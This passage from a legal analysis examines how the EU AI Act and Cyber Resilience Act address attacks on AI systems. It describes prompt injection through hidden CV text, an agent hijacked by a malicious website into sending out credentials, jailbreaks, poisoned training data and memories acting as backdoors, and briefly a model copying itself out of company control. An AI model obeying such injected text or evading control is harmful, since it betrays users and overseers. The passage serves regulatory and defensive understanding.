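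The Act does not define "acceptable". The provider makes the first judgement, and a notified body or market surveillance authority may later disagree. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, but Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance, which should at least prevent them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

Some defences also reduce accuracy, which is another requirement of Article 15. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how their measures interact and to find an appropriate balance between the requirements. A provider may therefore stop strengthening a medical system against manipulated images if going further would make the system miss many more real tumours.

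### Accidents and attacks

Suppose an AI system that reads X-rays misses a tumour because the image differs slightly from the ones it was trained on. If the hospital's new machine caused the difference, paragraph 4 applies, which requires the system to be "as resilient as possible". If someone altered the image on purpose, paragraph 5 applies, which requires only that it be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for accidents is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over faults than over attackers.

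The wording supports this inference only weakly. "As resilient as possible" does not require the impossible, while "resilient" alone has no such limit, so one could argue that the standard for attacks is stricter. The word "appropriate" in paragraphs 1 and 5 makes that reading unlikely. If an attack endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 9(5) already requires the provider to reduce the risk as far as technically feasible, which is close to "as resilient as possible". Any difference between the two standards is therefore probably greatest for attacks that cause only commercial harm.

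A provider cannot use good test results on accidental changes under paragraph 4 as proof of compliance with paragraph 5, which covers attacks. Accidental changes are more or less random, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. A system can cope well with noisy images and still fail on an image designed to fool it.

Paragraph 4 requires special care with systems that keep learning after sale, because their biased outputs can influence the data they learn from next. If a CV tool learns from recruiters' choices, and recruiters mostly choose from its shortlists, its early mistakes may reinforce themselves. An attacker could poison the tool through the same channel by submitting false records. Checking incoming data would help against both problems, but the provider must reduce the risk of accidental feedback "as far as possible" and the risk of deliberate poisoning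 to an appropriate degree.

Part of the confusion comes from the Act's legislative history. According to Nolte and colleagues, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it under cybersecurity. Recital 27 still follows the 2019 guidelines, and recital 75, which accompanies paragraph 4, also refers to "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether that term means the same as "robustness" in the article.

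The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to cover accidental as well as deliberate causes. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate from a scheme under that law can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that it covers them. Nolte and colleagues see this link as a sign that the broader definition applies to the AI Act too. The July 2026 amendments add a similar link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

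For a provider, this uncertainty is mostly about what to call the problem. The provider owes both duties, so it cannot escape responsibility for a manipulated X-ray by arguing that the problem was one of robustness.

### People and procedures

Paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures" against faults, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions against attacks. Organisational measures include staff training, rules about who may change the training data, and a named person to handle vulnerability reports. Nolte and colleagues note that other EU laws, including the GDPR, expressly require both kinds of measure for security, and that legal scholars criticised the omission when the Act was still a proposal.

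The omission looks serious in Cline's case. The company failed to answer a vulnerability report and failed to delete the right credential, and no filter inside its AI agent would have prevented either failure.

But other parts of the Act largely fill the gap. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system with written procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and filtering data, and for testing before, during and after development. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use a system according to its instructions. Nolte and colleagues think the deployers' duty reduces the uncertainty. The verbs in paragraph 5 also suggest that organisational measures are needed, because a provider can hardly "respond to" an attack without people who know what to do. But if a provider has good technical defences and careless staff,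 an authority may still have to base its case on Article 17 instead of Article 15.

### The system and the model inside it

Most published research on these attacks tests models, but Article 15 applies to systems. A system includes the model and other components, such as user interfaces, sensors, databases, and the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs. A provider therefore cannot simply cite a model's score from a research paper in its file as evidence about its product.

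*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the original proposal, concluded that the cybersecurity duty applies to the system as a whole and not directly to its internal components. On this view, a system with a vulnerable model can comply if other measures effectively reduce the risk. The report also warned that such measures will not always be enough, and that some high-risk systems using new AI technologies may be unable to comply at all. Their providers would have to redesign them or keep them off the market.

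Nolte and colleagues, writing about the adopted text, focus more on the components. They argue that providers must assess each component individually and then combine the results into an assessment of the whole system, because the list refers separately to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model.

The two readings are compatible, but combining results is difficult because components that pass separate tests can still fail together. In a typical CV-screening system, one program extracts the text from each file and a model then scores it. The program works correctly if it extracts every word, including words in white type, and the model may process that text as its developers expect. The attack succeeds because the model acts on text that the recruiter never sees, and a tester would have to submit a complete CV to discover this. Component tests can help locate a weakness,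 but only a test of the whole system can show whether the provider's other safeguards make up for it.

The Joint Research Centre's reading also carries the risk that a provider will cite human review as compensation for a weak model, although people tend to accept a computer's suggestions. Article 14 calls this tendency automation bias and requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of it. If a recruiter reads only the top ten CVs, human review does little to help an applicant whom a manipulated ranking has moved down to place 300.

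### What the provider has to document

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. It must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities and notified bodies what they need to check this. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, several of which bear directly on attacks:

- which pre-trained systems or tools from third parties the provider used, and how it modified them
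- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- which trade-offs the provider made between the different requirements
- how it tested the system, with the metrics, the logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- which cybersecurity measures it has put in place.

The entries on data and third-party components help against poisoning even though they do not mention it. An assessor who finds no information about where a downloaded model came from knows that the provider could not have checked it properly. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This will save the companies work, but if the form required too little information about data and suppliers, assessors would miss the gaps they need to see.

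The instructions for use must cover attacks as well. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare only the level of accuracy, but Article 13(3) also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that they have tested and that customers can expect. Providers must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. An employer could learn from the instructions that the CV tool is unreliable with scanned documents, or that nobody tested it on CVs in Polish. Because the instructions reach every customer and may well leak, the provider has to describe a weakness precisely enough for a recruiter to take precautions, without showing applicants how to exploit it.

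It is less clear how a provider should state a "level" of cybersecurity. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it does not mention cybersecurity by name. A claim such as "high resistance to attacks" would be of little use to an employer. The provider would serve the article's purpose much better by stating which attacks it tried, how often they succeeded and what the attacker knew about the system.

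### When the duties apply

All these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in the regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The amending regulation cannot date from 29 May, the date given in Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, because it refers to the Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June.

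According to the regulation's recitals, the burden on companies is heavier than expected because standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Marcelin reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026 and that the others were still in development. Official guidance may arrive before the other standards. The Commission's plans for 2026, listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, include guidelines on the high-risk requirements. But the draft that the Commission published in May dealt only with which systems count as high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

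The duties may never apply in full to some products, because a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 15, where certain product laws in Annex I already provide equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. It may not lower the overall level of protection, so a product law that requires only general cybersecurity should not be enough to justify setting aside Article 15's list of attacks.

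Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a CV tool put on the market in November 2027 for years without its provider having to meet Article 15, even if new attacks appear. The rule might discourage repairs, because replacing a poisoned model could count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

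## Which attacks and systems does the EU's explicit requirement leave out?

Article 15(5) does not list several important attacks, but its general duty of resilience covers most of them. The larger gap is that the Act's cybersecurity requirements don't apply to many systems. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out many AI agents, and the separate cybersecurity rules for general-purpose models apply only to the most capable ones.

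### Prompt injection and hijacked agents

The list does not name prompt injection. The closest entry is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act equates with adversarial examples and model evasion. If a candidate hides an instruction to a screening model in a CV, telling it to approve them, that is an input designed to change the result, but the result may not count as a "mistake". Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a provider could argue that a model which follows the hidden one is working as it should.

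That argument mistakes the model's task, which in this system is to assess candidates. Approving someone because of an instruction in the CV is an error in that task. Even if a court preferred the provider's reading, the general duty would still apply, because an outsider has altered the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues also treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. These are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety restrictions.

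Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 15 is broad enough to address many kinds of manipulation, but they argue that its list is "not well-suited to AI agents". The list covers tampering at specific points, such as the training data or a single input, whereas someone who hijacks an agent may have it carry out a long series of actions that are each harmless on their own. In one of their examples, a hijacked assistant that gives financial or health advice could keep giving helpful answers but steer the user over time by stressing some facts and framing the options in a particular way.

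They also describe a real case that fits the list much better. Attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's Antigravity, an AI agent, followed them and sent out a user's credentials and code. A tester could reproduce that attack with one malicious page. By contrast, no single answer from the hijacked adviser would fail a test, although the general duty applies because the attacker has plainly altered the system's use. A provider working through the list may therefore test only single inputs, not sequences.

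*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats indirect prompt injection as part of the Act's cybersecurity duty (it cites Article 15(4), but the duty is in 15(5)). It infers from this duty that an agent must not be able to do anything its user has no right to do, and that the provider must enforce this limit outside the model. A line in the agent's instructions such as "do not delete files" does not count as a security control, because an injection may override it. For example, the provider of an agent that summarises emails should give it permission to read them but no technical means of sending or deleting any.

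The Act does not spell out these demands, but they are a reasonable account of what "appropriate" protection means for an agent. Even when a provider meets them, an agent can do damage with the permissions it needs, and Nannini and colleagues report that current defences do not prevent this. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that narrow permissions limit the damage but do not stop injected instructions from steering an agent. For example, a recruitment agent that has to send rejection emails could reject the wrong people. If the provider cannot reduce that risk to an acceptable level, Article 9 leaves it little choice but to take the task away from the agent or have a person approve each email.

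The survey also reports that agents fail under indirect attacks even when the underlying model seems to perform well. A provider therefore cannot treat the model's good results as evidence that the agent is secure.

### Attacks that slow or overload a system

An attacker can slow a system by flooding it with requests, or by writing a prompt that makes a language model produce an extremely long answer. The answers may all be correct but arrive too late. Such a delay is hard to call a "mistake" by the model, and no other entry on the list clearly covers it.

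The general duty applies if the delay is severe enough. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a system that ranks emergency calls cannot do that if it takes ten minutes to respond. Nolte and colleagues count such denial-of-service attacks among the threats that Article 15(5) addresses. The robustness duty in paragraph 4 also helps because it suggests backup systems against faults, and a backup can take over whatever the cause of the failure. However, a backup that runs the same model may fail on the same prompt.

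An attack that only raises the provider's computing bill probably falls outside Article 15, since the system still does its job.

### Poisoned documents and memories

Many systems look up documents while running and add them to the model's input. For example, a medical assistant might search a database of treatment guidelines. An attacker who inserts a false guideline into the database can change the assistant's answers without touching its training data.

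Article 15(5) describes data poisoning as manipulation of "the training data set", so its data poisoning entry does not cover the false guideline. The draft European cybersecurity standard uses the term more broadly. The data quality rules in Article 10 do not cover the guideline either. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, they apply to the data sets that providers use for training, validation and testing. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this focus because an agent may take in new data in real time, before anyone can process or check it.

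Whether another entry on the list applies depends on what the document contains. If it contains instructions to the model, it is an indirect prompt injection. If it contains only a plausible false claim, the model may summarise it accurately, and a doctor who read the same page might believe it too. The vulnerability is then elsewhere in the system, for instance in a database that accepts documents from anyone. The general duty covers this vulnerability because the database is part of the system. Article 9 also requires the provider to address the risk to patients, regardless of how the false guideline entered the system.

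Agents that keep notes between sessions raise a similar problem. According to research that Nannini and colleagues cite, a poisoned memory can act like a backdoor, changing an agent's behaviour only under particular conditions, without anyone retraining the model. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to save regular versions of an agent's memory, tools and rules to help trace a change in behaviour to its cause. They argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements without some way of tracing such changes.

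### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

The general duty fills these gaps only if the attacker is an "unauthorised third party", a term the Act does not define. If "unauthorised" means lacking permission to manipulate the result, an outside job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV qualifies.

Not every attempt to get a favourable result from the software is an attack. Applicants have long copied words from job advertisements, and a recruiter can see and judge those words, whereas an instruction in white type is hidden from the recruiter. This distinction seems sensible, although the Act does not make it.

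An employee seeking a promotion could hide the same line in a CV, with the same effect, and AI systems used for promotion decisions also count as high-risk. "Third party" makes more sense as anyone who acts outside the role that the provider and deployer have given them. If it meant only someone from outside the organisation, the duty would cover the external candidate's trick but not the employee's. The provider of the screening tool hardly needs to settle the question, because a filter that removes hidden text works on both CVs.

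Insiders with special access are a harder case, because defences against outsiders often do not stop them. A recital in the amending regulation also describes the high-risk requirements as addressing "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties", and an engineer who plants a backdoor in the provider's own model is not a third party in any ordinary sense.

The subparagraph that lists the attacks requires measures against attempts to manipulate the training data, and it does not limit these to attempts by outsiders. A provider could reply that this subparagraph only fills in the detail of the general duty, and so covers only outsiders too. But Article 15(1) separately requires appropriate cybersecurity without that limit, and security specialists routinely plan for dishonest staff. An authority would have a reasonable case against a provider that let any employee change the training data without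 leaving a record.

Data suppliers are easier to classify as third parties because Article 25(4) of the Act refers to "the third party that supplies" a model, tool or service to the provider of a high-risk system. A company that sells training data has permission to deliver it but not to sabotage it, so the general duty should cover deliberate poisoning by a supplier.

Legitimate users are the remaining group. Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to get around a system's safeguards, although the text mentions only third parties. Article 9's rules on foreseeable misuse are a firmer basis for covering a recruiter who manipulates the employer's own tool, because the recruiter is using the system for something other than its purpose.

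### Systems that are not high-risk

Cline's bug-sorting agent would have fallen outside Article 15 even if the high-risk rules had already applied, because sorting bug reports is not a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues classify coding agents as subject to transparency duties under the AI Act, and recruitment agents as subject to all the high-risk requirements. Both kinds of agent may use the same model and have the same weakness to injected instructions.

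The boundary depends on the system's intended purpose, which is hard to pin down for a general-purpose assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this approach, some providers of general assistants will have to comply with Article 15 or rewrite their marketing.

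Other EU laws protect the remaining systems unevenly. The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, including agents, but its requirements address cybersecurity, not every way a product might hurt someone. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, but Nannini and colleagues think it probably does not cover purely software agents. The regulation's definition of a product does not mention standalone software, although the same legislature expressly included software in the Product Liability Directive at about the same time.

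One rule in the AI Act has applied to systems of every risk level since 2 December 2026. It prohibits providers from selling AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent this. Foreseeable misuse here includes getting around the safeguards, so the rule in effect requires systems to resist jailbreaks, but only for these kinds of material. For example, an image generator could be illegal if its filter fails when users reword their requests.

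### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Large language models are the main example. The Act regulates these models separately from the systems that contain them. Among these models, its duties concerning attacks apply only to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could do significant harm across the EU market or society. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

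Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not list particular attacks, but the European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists several threats, including the circumvention of safety measures, unauthorised access and model theft.

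The recital gives theft more attention than Article 15 does because someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards and use it for anything. It does not name poisoning or evasion. Nolte and colleagues infer that its reference to "cyberattacks" includes the attacks listed in Article 15, and the recital does suggest securing data sets, which would make poisoning harder. But this is an inference from a non-binding text, so these attacks are only partly covered.

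Providers must do this testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", which narrows the requirement further. A weakness that lets applicants manipulate one employer's candidate rankings would not count as a systemic risk. It might if it were in a model that thousands of recruitment tools share, but the Act does not say how widespread the harm has to be.

### What the Code of Practice adds

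The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how providers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. They must also test models in realistic conditions, including as agents with tools.

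All four risks concern harm that a model might cause. Attacks on the model matter mainly when they lead to such harm, for example when a jailbreak gets it to explain how to make a weapon. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's safeguards work best against a single harmful request and much less well when an agent causes harm through a long sequence of steps.

The Code is more specific about theft. Signatories must define a security goal based on the threats they can foresee, and protect the model with measures such as encryption, access controls and simulated attacks. They must also guard against their own staff, whom Article 15(5) may not cover, and against the model copying itself out of the company's control. According to METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, the duty to protect unreleased models does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download,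 presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

Sources disagree about the Code's legal effect. Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with it gives a presumption of conformity, but according to a recital in the amending regulation, codes of practice do not. Marcelin notes that only harmonised standards can give this presumption, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not guarantee that the provider will be found compliant.

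The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls as enforcement measures, and the Commission can now also impose fines. It can already act against the developer of a leading model for poor security, but no authority can enforce Article 15 against the provider of a CV-screening tool until December 2027.

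Once both sets of rules apply, different authorities may supervise the model and the tool. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises both if they come from the same company or group. If a recruitment firm builds its tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool, and that authority and the AI Office might each see only part of a weakness that arises from combining the model and the tool.

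### High-risk systems built on someone else's model

Suppose the recruitment firm chooses a small language model without systemic risk. The model's maker has no duty under the AI Act to test it against attacks or secure it. The firm must still make its CV tool comply with Article 15, so it needs to know how the model behaves under attack and where its training data came from.

Under Article 53 of the Act, makers of general-purpose models must give the firm enough documentation for a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this requirement too vague, because a maker could report good overall performance and add a few general warnings, and the firm would have little means of demanding more. Article 53 exempts makers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk.

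Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendments added AI models to the things a supplier might provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

It is unclear how this will work for a model anyone can download. The maker may never learn that the recruitment firm exists. The licence is arguably a written agreement, but a standard licence that disclaims all responsibility would not give the firm what Article 25(4) requires. With a closed model, the firm can at least negotiate, but a small firm has little influence over a large developer and may have to choose another supplier.

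The amended Article 25(2) applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. If an employer repurposes a general office assistant to screen CVs, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider must then cooperate, which includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Known weaknesses to prompt injection should count as failure modes.

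The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably do so, because under the draft guidelines the same exclusion, if applied consistently, also helps keep their own product out of the high-risk category. An employer that ignores the exclusion becomes responsible for the system and has no right to help under Article 25(2).

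Even a cooperative supplier may truthfully report that it knows of no backdoors because it had no duty to look for them and never did. The recruitment firm can test the finished tool for prompt injection itself and restrict what the model can do, but it has far less chance of finding a backdoor planted before it downloaded the model. Choosing a model with systemic risk would help less than one might expect, because its maker will have tested for weapons and cyberattacks rather than for manipulated CVs.

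## Can compliance with a general cybersecurity law stand in for protection against AI-specific attacks?

Compliance with a general cybersecurity law can count as compliance with the AI Act's rules on attacks, but only if the maker also shows that its product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The maker can't truthfully show this without dealing with AI-specific attacks, but for many products nobody outside the company checks the claim before sale.

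### The Cyber Resilience Act

The general law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), adopted in October 2024. It covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to a device or network, such as routers, baby monitors and most computer programs. Part I of its Annex I lists the properties a product must have, including secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale. Part II sets out how manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities, which includes testing the product's security regularly and supplying updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

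The CRA and the AI Act overlap only in part. Most connected products are not high-risk AI systems, and some high-risk AI systems may not count as products under the CRA. A CV-screening program that employers install on their computers falls under the CRA, but it is less clear whether a program they use only through a web browser does.

### The three conditions

Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that also falls under the CRA and meets three conditions is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The July 2026 amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act, as Article 42(3). According to a recital in the amending regulation, the purpose was to make the rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact.

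The first condition is that the product meets the requirements in Part I. Most of these apply "where applicable", based on the maker's own cybersecurity risk assessment. The maker may leave out a requirement if it clearly justifies doing so in its technical documentation. If the maker leaves an attack out of the risk assessment, the rest of the compliance work can therefore easily omit it too.

Under the second condition, the maker's processes must meet Part II, which requires a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities, a policy for handling the reports, and a secure way to distribute updates. Article 15 covers little of this. A company that left a vulnerability report unanswered for weeks, as Cline did with the report about its bug-sorting agent, would struggle to meet this condition.

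The third condition is decisive for AI-specific attacks. The maker must demonstrate, in the declaration of conformity it issues under the CRA, "the achievement of the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15". Short accounts of the rule tend to omit this condition, which makes the rule sound much more generous than it is. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes Article 15's cybersecurity requirement as fulfilled if the product complies with Parts I and II. Nannini and colleagues say much the same but limit the effect to "the covered requirements".

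A declaration of conformity is poorly suited to demonstrating a level of protection, because it can only claim one. Annex V of the CRA lists its contents, which include the product's name, the maker's address, a statement of conformity, references to any standards used, and "additional information". The most sensible reading is that the declaration must expressly claim Article 15's level of protection, so one that mentions only the CRA should not be enough. The technical documentation, which must contain the risk assessment and test reports, then has to support that claim.

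The recitals word the condition slightly differently, treating a system as compliant "in so far as" the declaration covers Article 15's requirements. This suggests that the benefit can be partial. A maker whose declaration covers break-ins but not adversarial examples would then get credit for protection against break-ins and have to prove protection against adversarial examples separately. Under the article itself, the same maker would seem to get no credit. The difference matters less than it might appear, because the maker has to show how it protects the system against adversarial examples either way.

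Article 12 also leaves Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements unchanged. Engineers often class adversarial examples as a robustness problem, so a maker that relies on the CRA may still have to address them under Article 15.

### Which procedure applies, and from when

As a rule, the maker follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. A notified body involved in that procedure can also check the CRA's requirements, provided its competence to do so was assessed when it was designated.

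An exception applies to products that the CRA classes as important or critical, if the AI Act would let the provider assess them without an outside body. One example might be a network management system with an AI component that keeps critical digital infrastructure safe. Nannini and colleagues describe the result as a split assessment, in which the CRA's stricter procedure covers cybersecurity and the provider assesses the rest itself. The maker of such a system can avoid an outside assessment by fully applying harmonised standards. But as of 27 July 2026, the Official Journal did not yet cite any CRA standards, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu.

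An outside assessment may improve protection against AI-specific attacks, but the assessors will have been chosen for their knowledge of products such as firewalls and operating systems, and may know little about machine learning. Nannini and colleagues also point to a "missing AI vertical" in the CRA's standardisation programme, meaning it has no standard specifically for AI products.

The new Article 42(3) has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It has little practical effect so far, because neither Article 15 nor the CRA's product requirements apply yet. Article 15 will start to apply to uses such as recruitment on 2 December 2027, nine days before the CRA's requirements do. A provider that launches a product in those nine days would be wise to show compliance with Article 15 directly.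 This gap does not affect Annex I products, because the AI Act's duties for them start later.

### Could a maker pass without testing for poisoning or evasion?

The CRA's essential requirements do not mention AI. Some of them still fit particular attacks quite well, as the table shows.

| Attack | Closest requirement in the CRA | Where it may fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Protect the integrity of data | Training usually happens before there is a product, and planted data may look genuine |
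| Model poisoning | Take care when integrating components from others | The CRA defines software as computer code, and a model's parameters are numbers |
| Evasion | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Nobody has tampered with stored data, and the maker may not know of the weakness |
| Prompt injection | Protect the integrity of commands | The injected text may arrive through a channel meant for ordinary documents |
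| Extraction | Protect the confidentiality of data | The attacker may only send permitted queries |
| Overloading | Keep essential functions available | Little, since the CRA names denial-of-service attacks |

A maker that wanted to skip tests for poisoning and evasion could argue that only recitals connect the CRA to these attacks. Recital 77 of the AI Act and recital 51 of the CRA state, in nearly the same words, that the CRA risk assessment for a high-risk system should consider outsiders' attempts to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals are not binding, and considering a risk is less than testing for it. The maker could add that the third condition refers to a "level" of protection, and that Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without naming any attack. It could also argue that, because "deemed"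 is usually a stronger word in law than "presumed", an authority could not use Article 15's list to challenge a product that meets the conditions.

An authority would have better arguments than the maker. The third condition refers to Article 15 without restricting the reference to paragraph 1, and paragraph 5 requires measures against the named attacks where appropriate. It is hard to see how a maker could demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires without evidence about those attacks. The word "deemed" does not help the maker either, because it takes effect only once a product meets all three conditions.

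The CRA's articles also support the authority. Article 13 requires a risk assessment based on the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating conditions. Under the coverage test for general duties, that assessment should include published attacks on similar products. Part II also requires "effective and regular tests" of the product's security. On this view, the recitals only spell out what the binding text already implies.

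The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply. The CRA defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Researchers have fooled so many image classifiers that a very strict reading would keep every product containing one off the market. Authorities are unlikely to read the ban that strictly, but they could reasonably object to a product if someone had shown that a particular attack works on it. Manufacturers might then avoid looking for weaknesses, since a weakness that nobody has found is not "known". The duty in Part II to identify and document vulnerabilities removes most of that advantage.

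The CRA is also not so much stricter than the AI Act that its other requirements would make up for missing tests. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) argues that the AI Act's word "appropriate" is weaker than "state of the art" and does not match the CRA. But Annex I of the CRA also requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and it mentions the state of the art only for protecting confidential data, for instance by encryption.

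The authority's reading seems right overall. A maker can leave out a particular test if it gives a good reason in its risk assessment, for example that its own staff collected and checked all the training data. If the file covers neither attack, the maker should lose the benefit of Article 12. But if the law allows the maker to assess itself, an authority might not read the file until something has gone wrong.

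Official guidance could settle much of this. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* (2025) reported that the Commission would explain how the two Acts fit together, and that a group of stakeholders and national authorities would first meet in November 2025. By December the group had listed open questions, including overlapping security duties and assessment procedures, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* (2025).

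Guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act relates to the AI Act does not seem to be out yet. A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) left the subject to possible later guidance. The Commission published the final version on 27 July 2026. The summary on cyberresilienceact.eu covers topics such as open-source software, updates and incident reporting, but not the AI Act.

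### An example: a camera at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a company sells cities a camera that watches a pedestrian crossing and keeps the light red for cars until everyone is across. The camera connects to the city's network, so the CRA covers it. It is probably also a high-risk AI system, because Annex III of the AI Act includes safety components used in managing road traffic. The company itself may assess the camera, because the CRA's list of important products includes home security cameras but not traffic cameras.

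The company's engineers do good work on ordinary cybersecurity. They encrypt the video, protect the settings with a strong password, sign the updates and list every software component. Their risk assessment covers only people who might break into the camera over the network.

Then someone tapes a life-size photograph of a pedestrian to a lamp post, and the light stays red all evening because the detector registers the photograph as a person. A printed pattern in the right place could make the detector miss real people, which would be far more dangerous. Neither attack requires a password, and encrypting the video prevents neither, because the attacker changes the scene in front of the camera and leaves the video data alone.

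The company might still argue that it meets the first condition, since it knew of no exploitable vulnerability and kept its data intact. It can meet the second by accepting reports of the problem and working on a fix. But it fails the third, because it has to claim in its declaration the level of protection that Article 15 requires, and nothing in the file deals with inputs designed to make the model fail.

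The engineers could improve the file with some fairly simple work. They could put photographs and printed patterns at a test crossing and record how often the detector fails. They could also limit the damage by programming a minimum crossing time that the camera cannot shorten and a maximum time it can stop traffic. These limits would help even against a trick nobody had thought to test, though a slow walker might still be on the road when the minimum time ran out.

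Poisoning needs different evidence. If the company downloaded a pre-trained detector and built it into the camera, the CRA's duty to take care with third-party components arguably applies. But street photographs that it bought and used only for training never became a component of the camera. The AI Act's data quality rules, which Article 12 of the CRA does not replace, fill part of this gap by requiring the company to know where its training data came from.

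Failing the third condition would not by itself make the camera illegal, but the company would then have to show compliance with Article 15 directly, which would require much the same tests. Even if the company met all three conditions, Article 9 of the AI Act would still require it to reduce foreseeable risks to pedestrians. Leaving the tests out therefore gains the company very little legally, but it does save money, which may be tempting if nobody is likely to read the file.

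### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

Article 42(2) of the AI Act offers a different route, through the mostly voluntary certification schemes that the EU can set up under its Cybersecurity Act. A certificate gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements once the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The article expressly limits this presumption to the requirements that the certificate covers.

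This route is currently of little use against AI-specific attacks. The first EU scheme, the EUCC, applies the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. According to a recital of the CRA, the EUCC covers the products that the CRA classes as critical, such as smartcards and smart meter gateways. There seems to be no EU scheme designed for AI systems yet.

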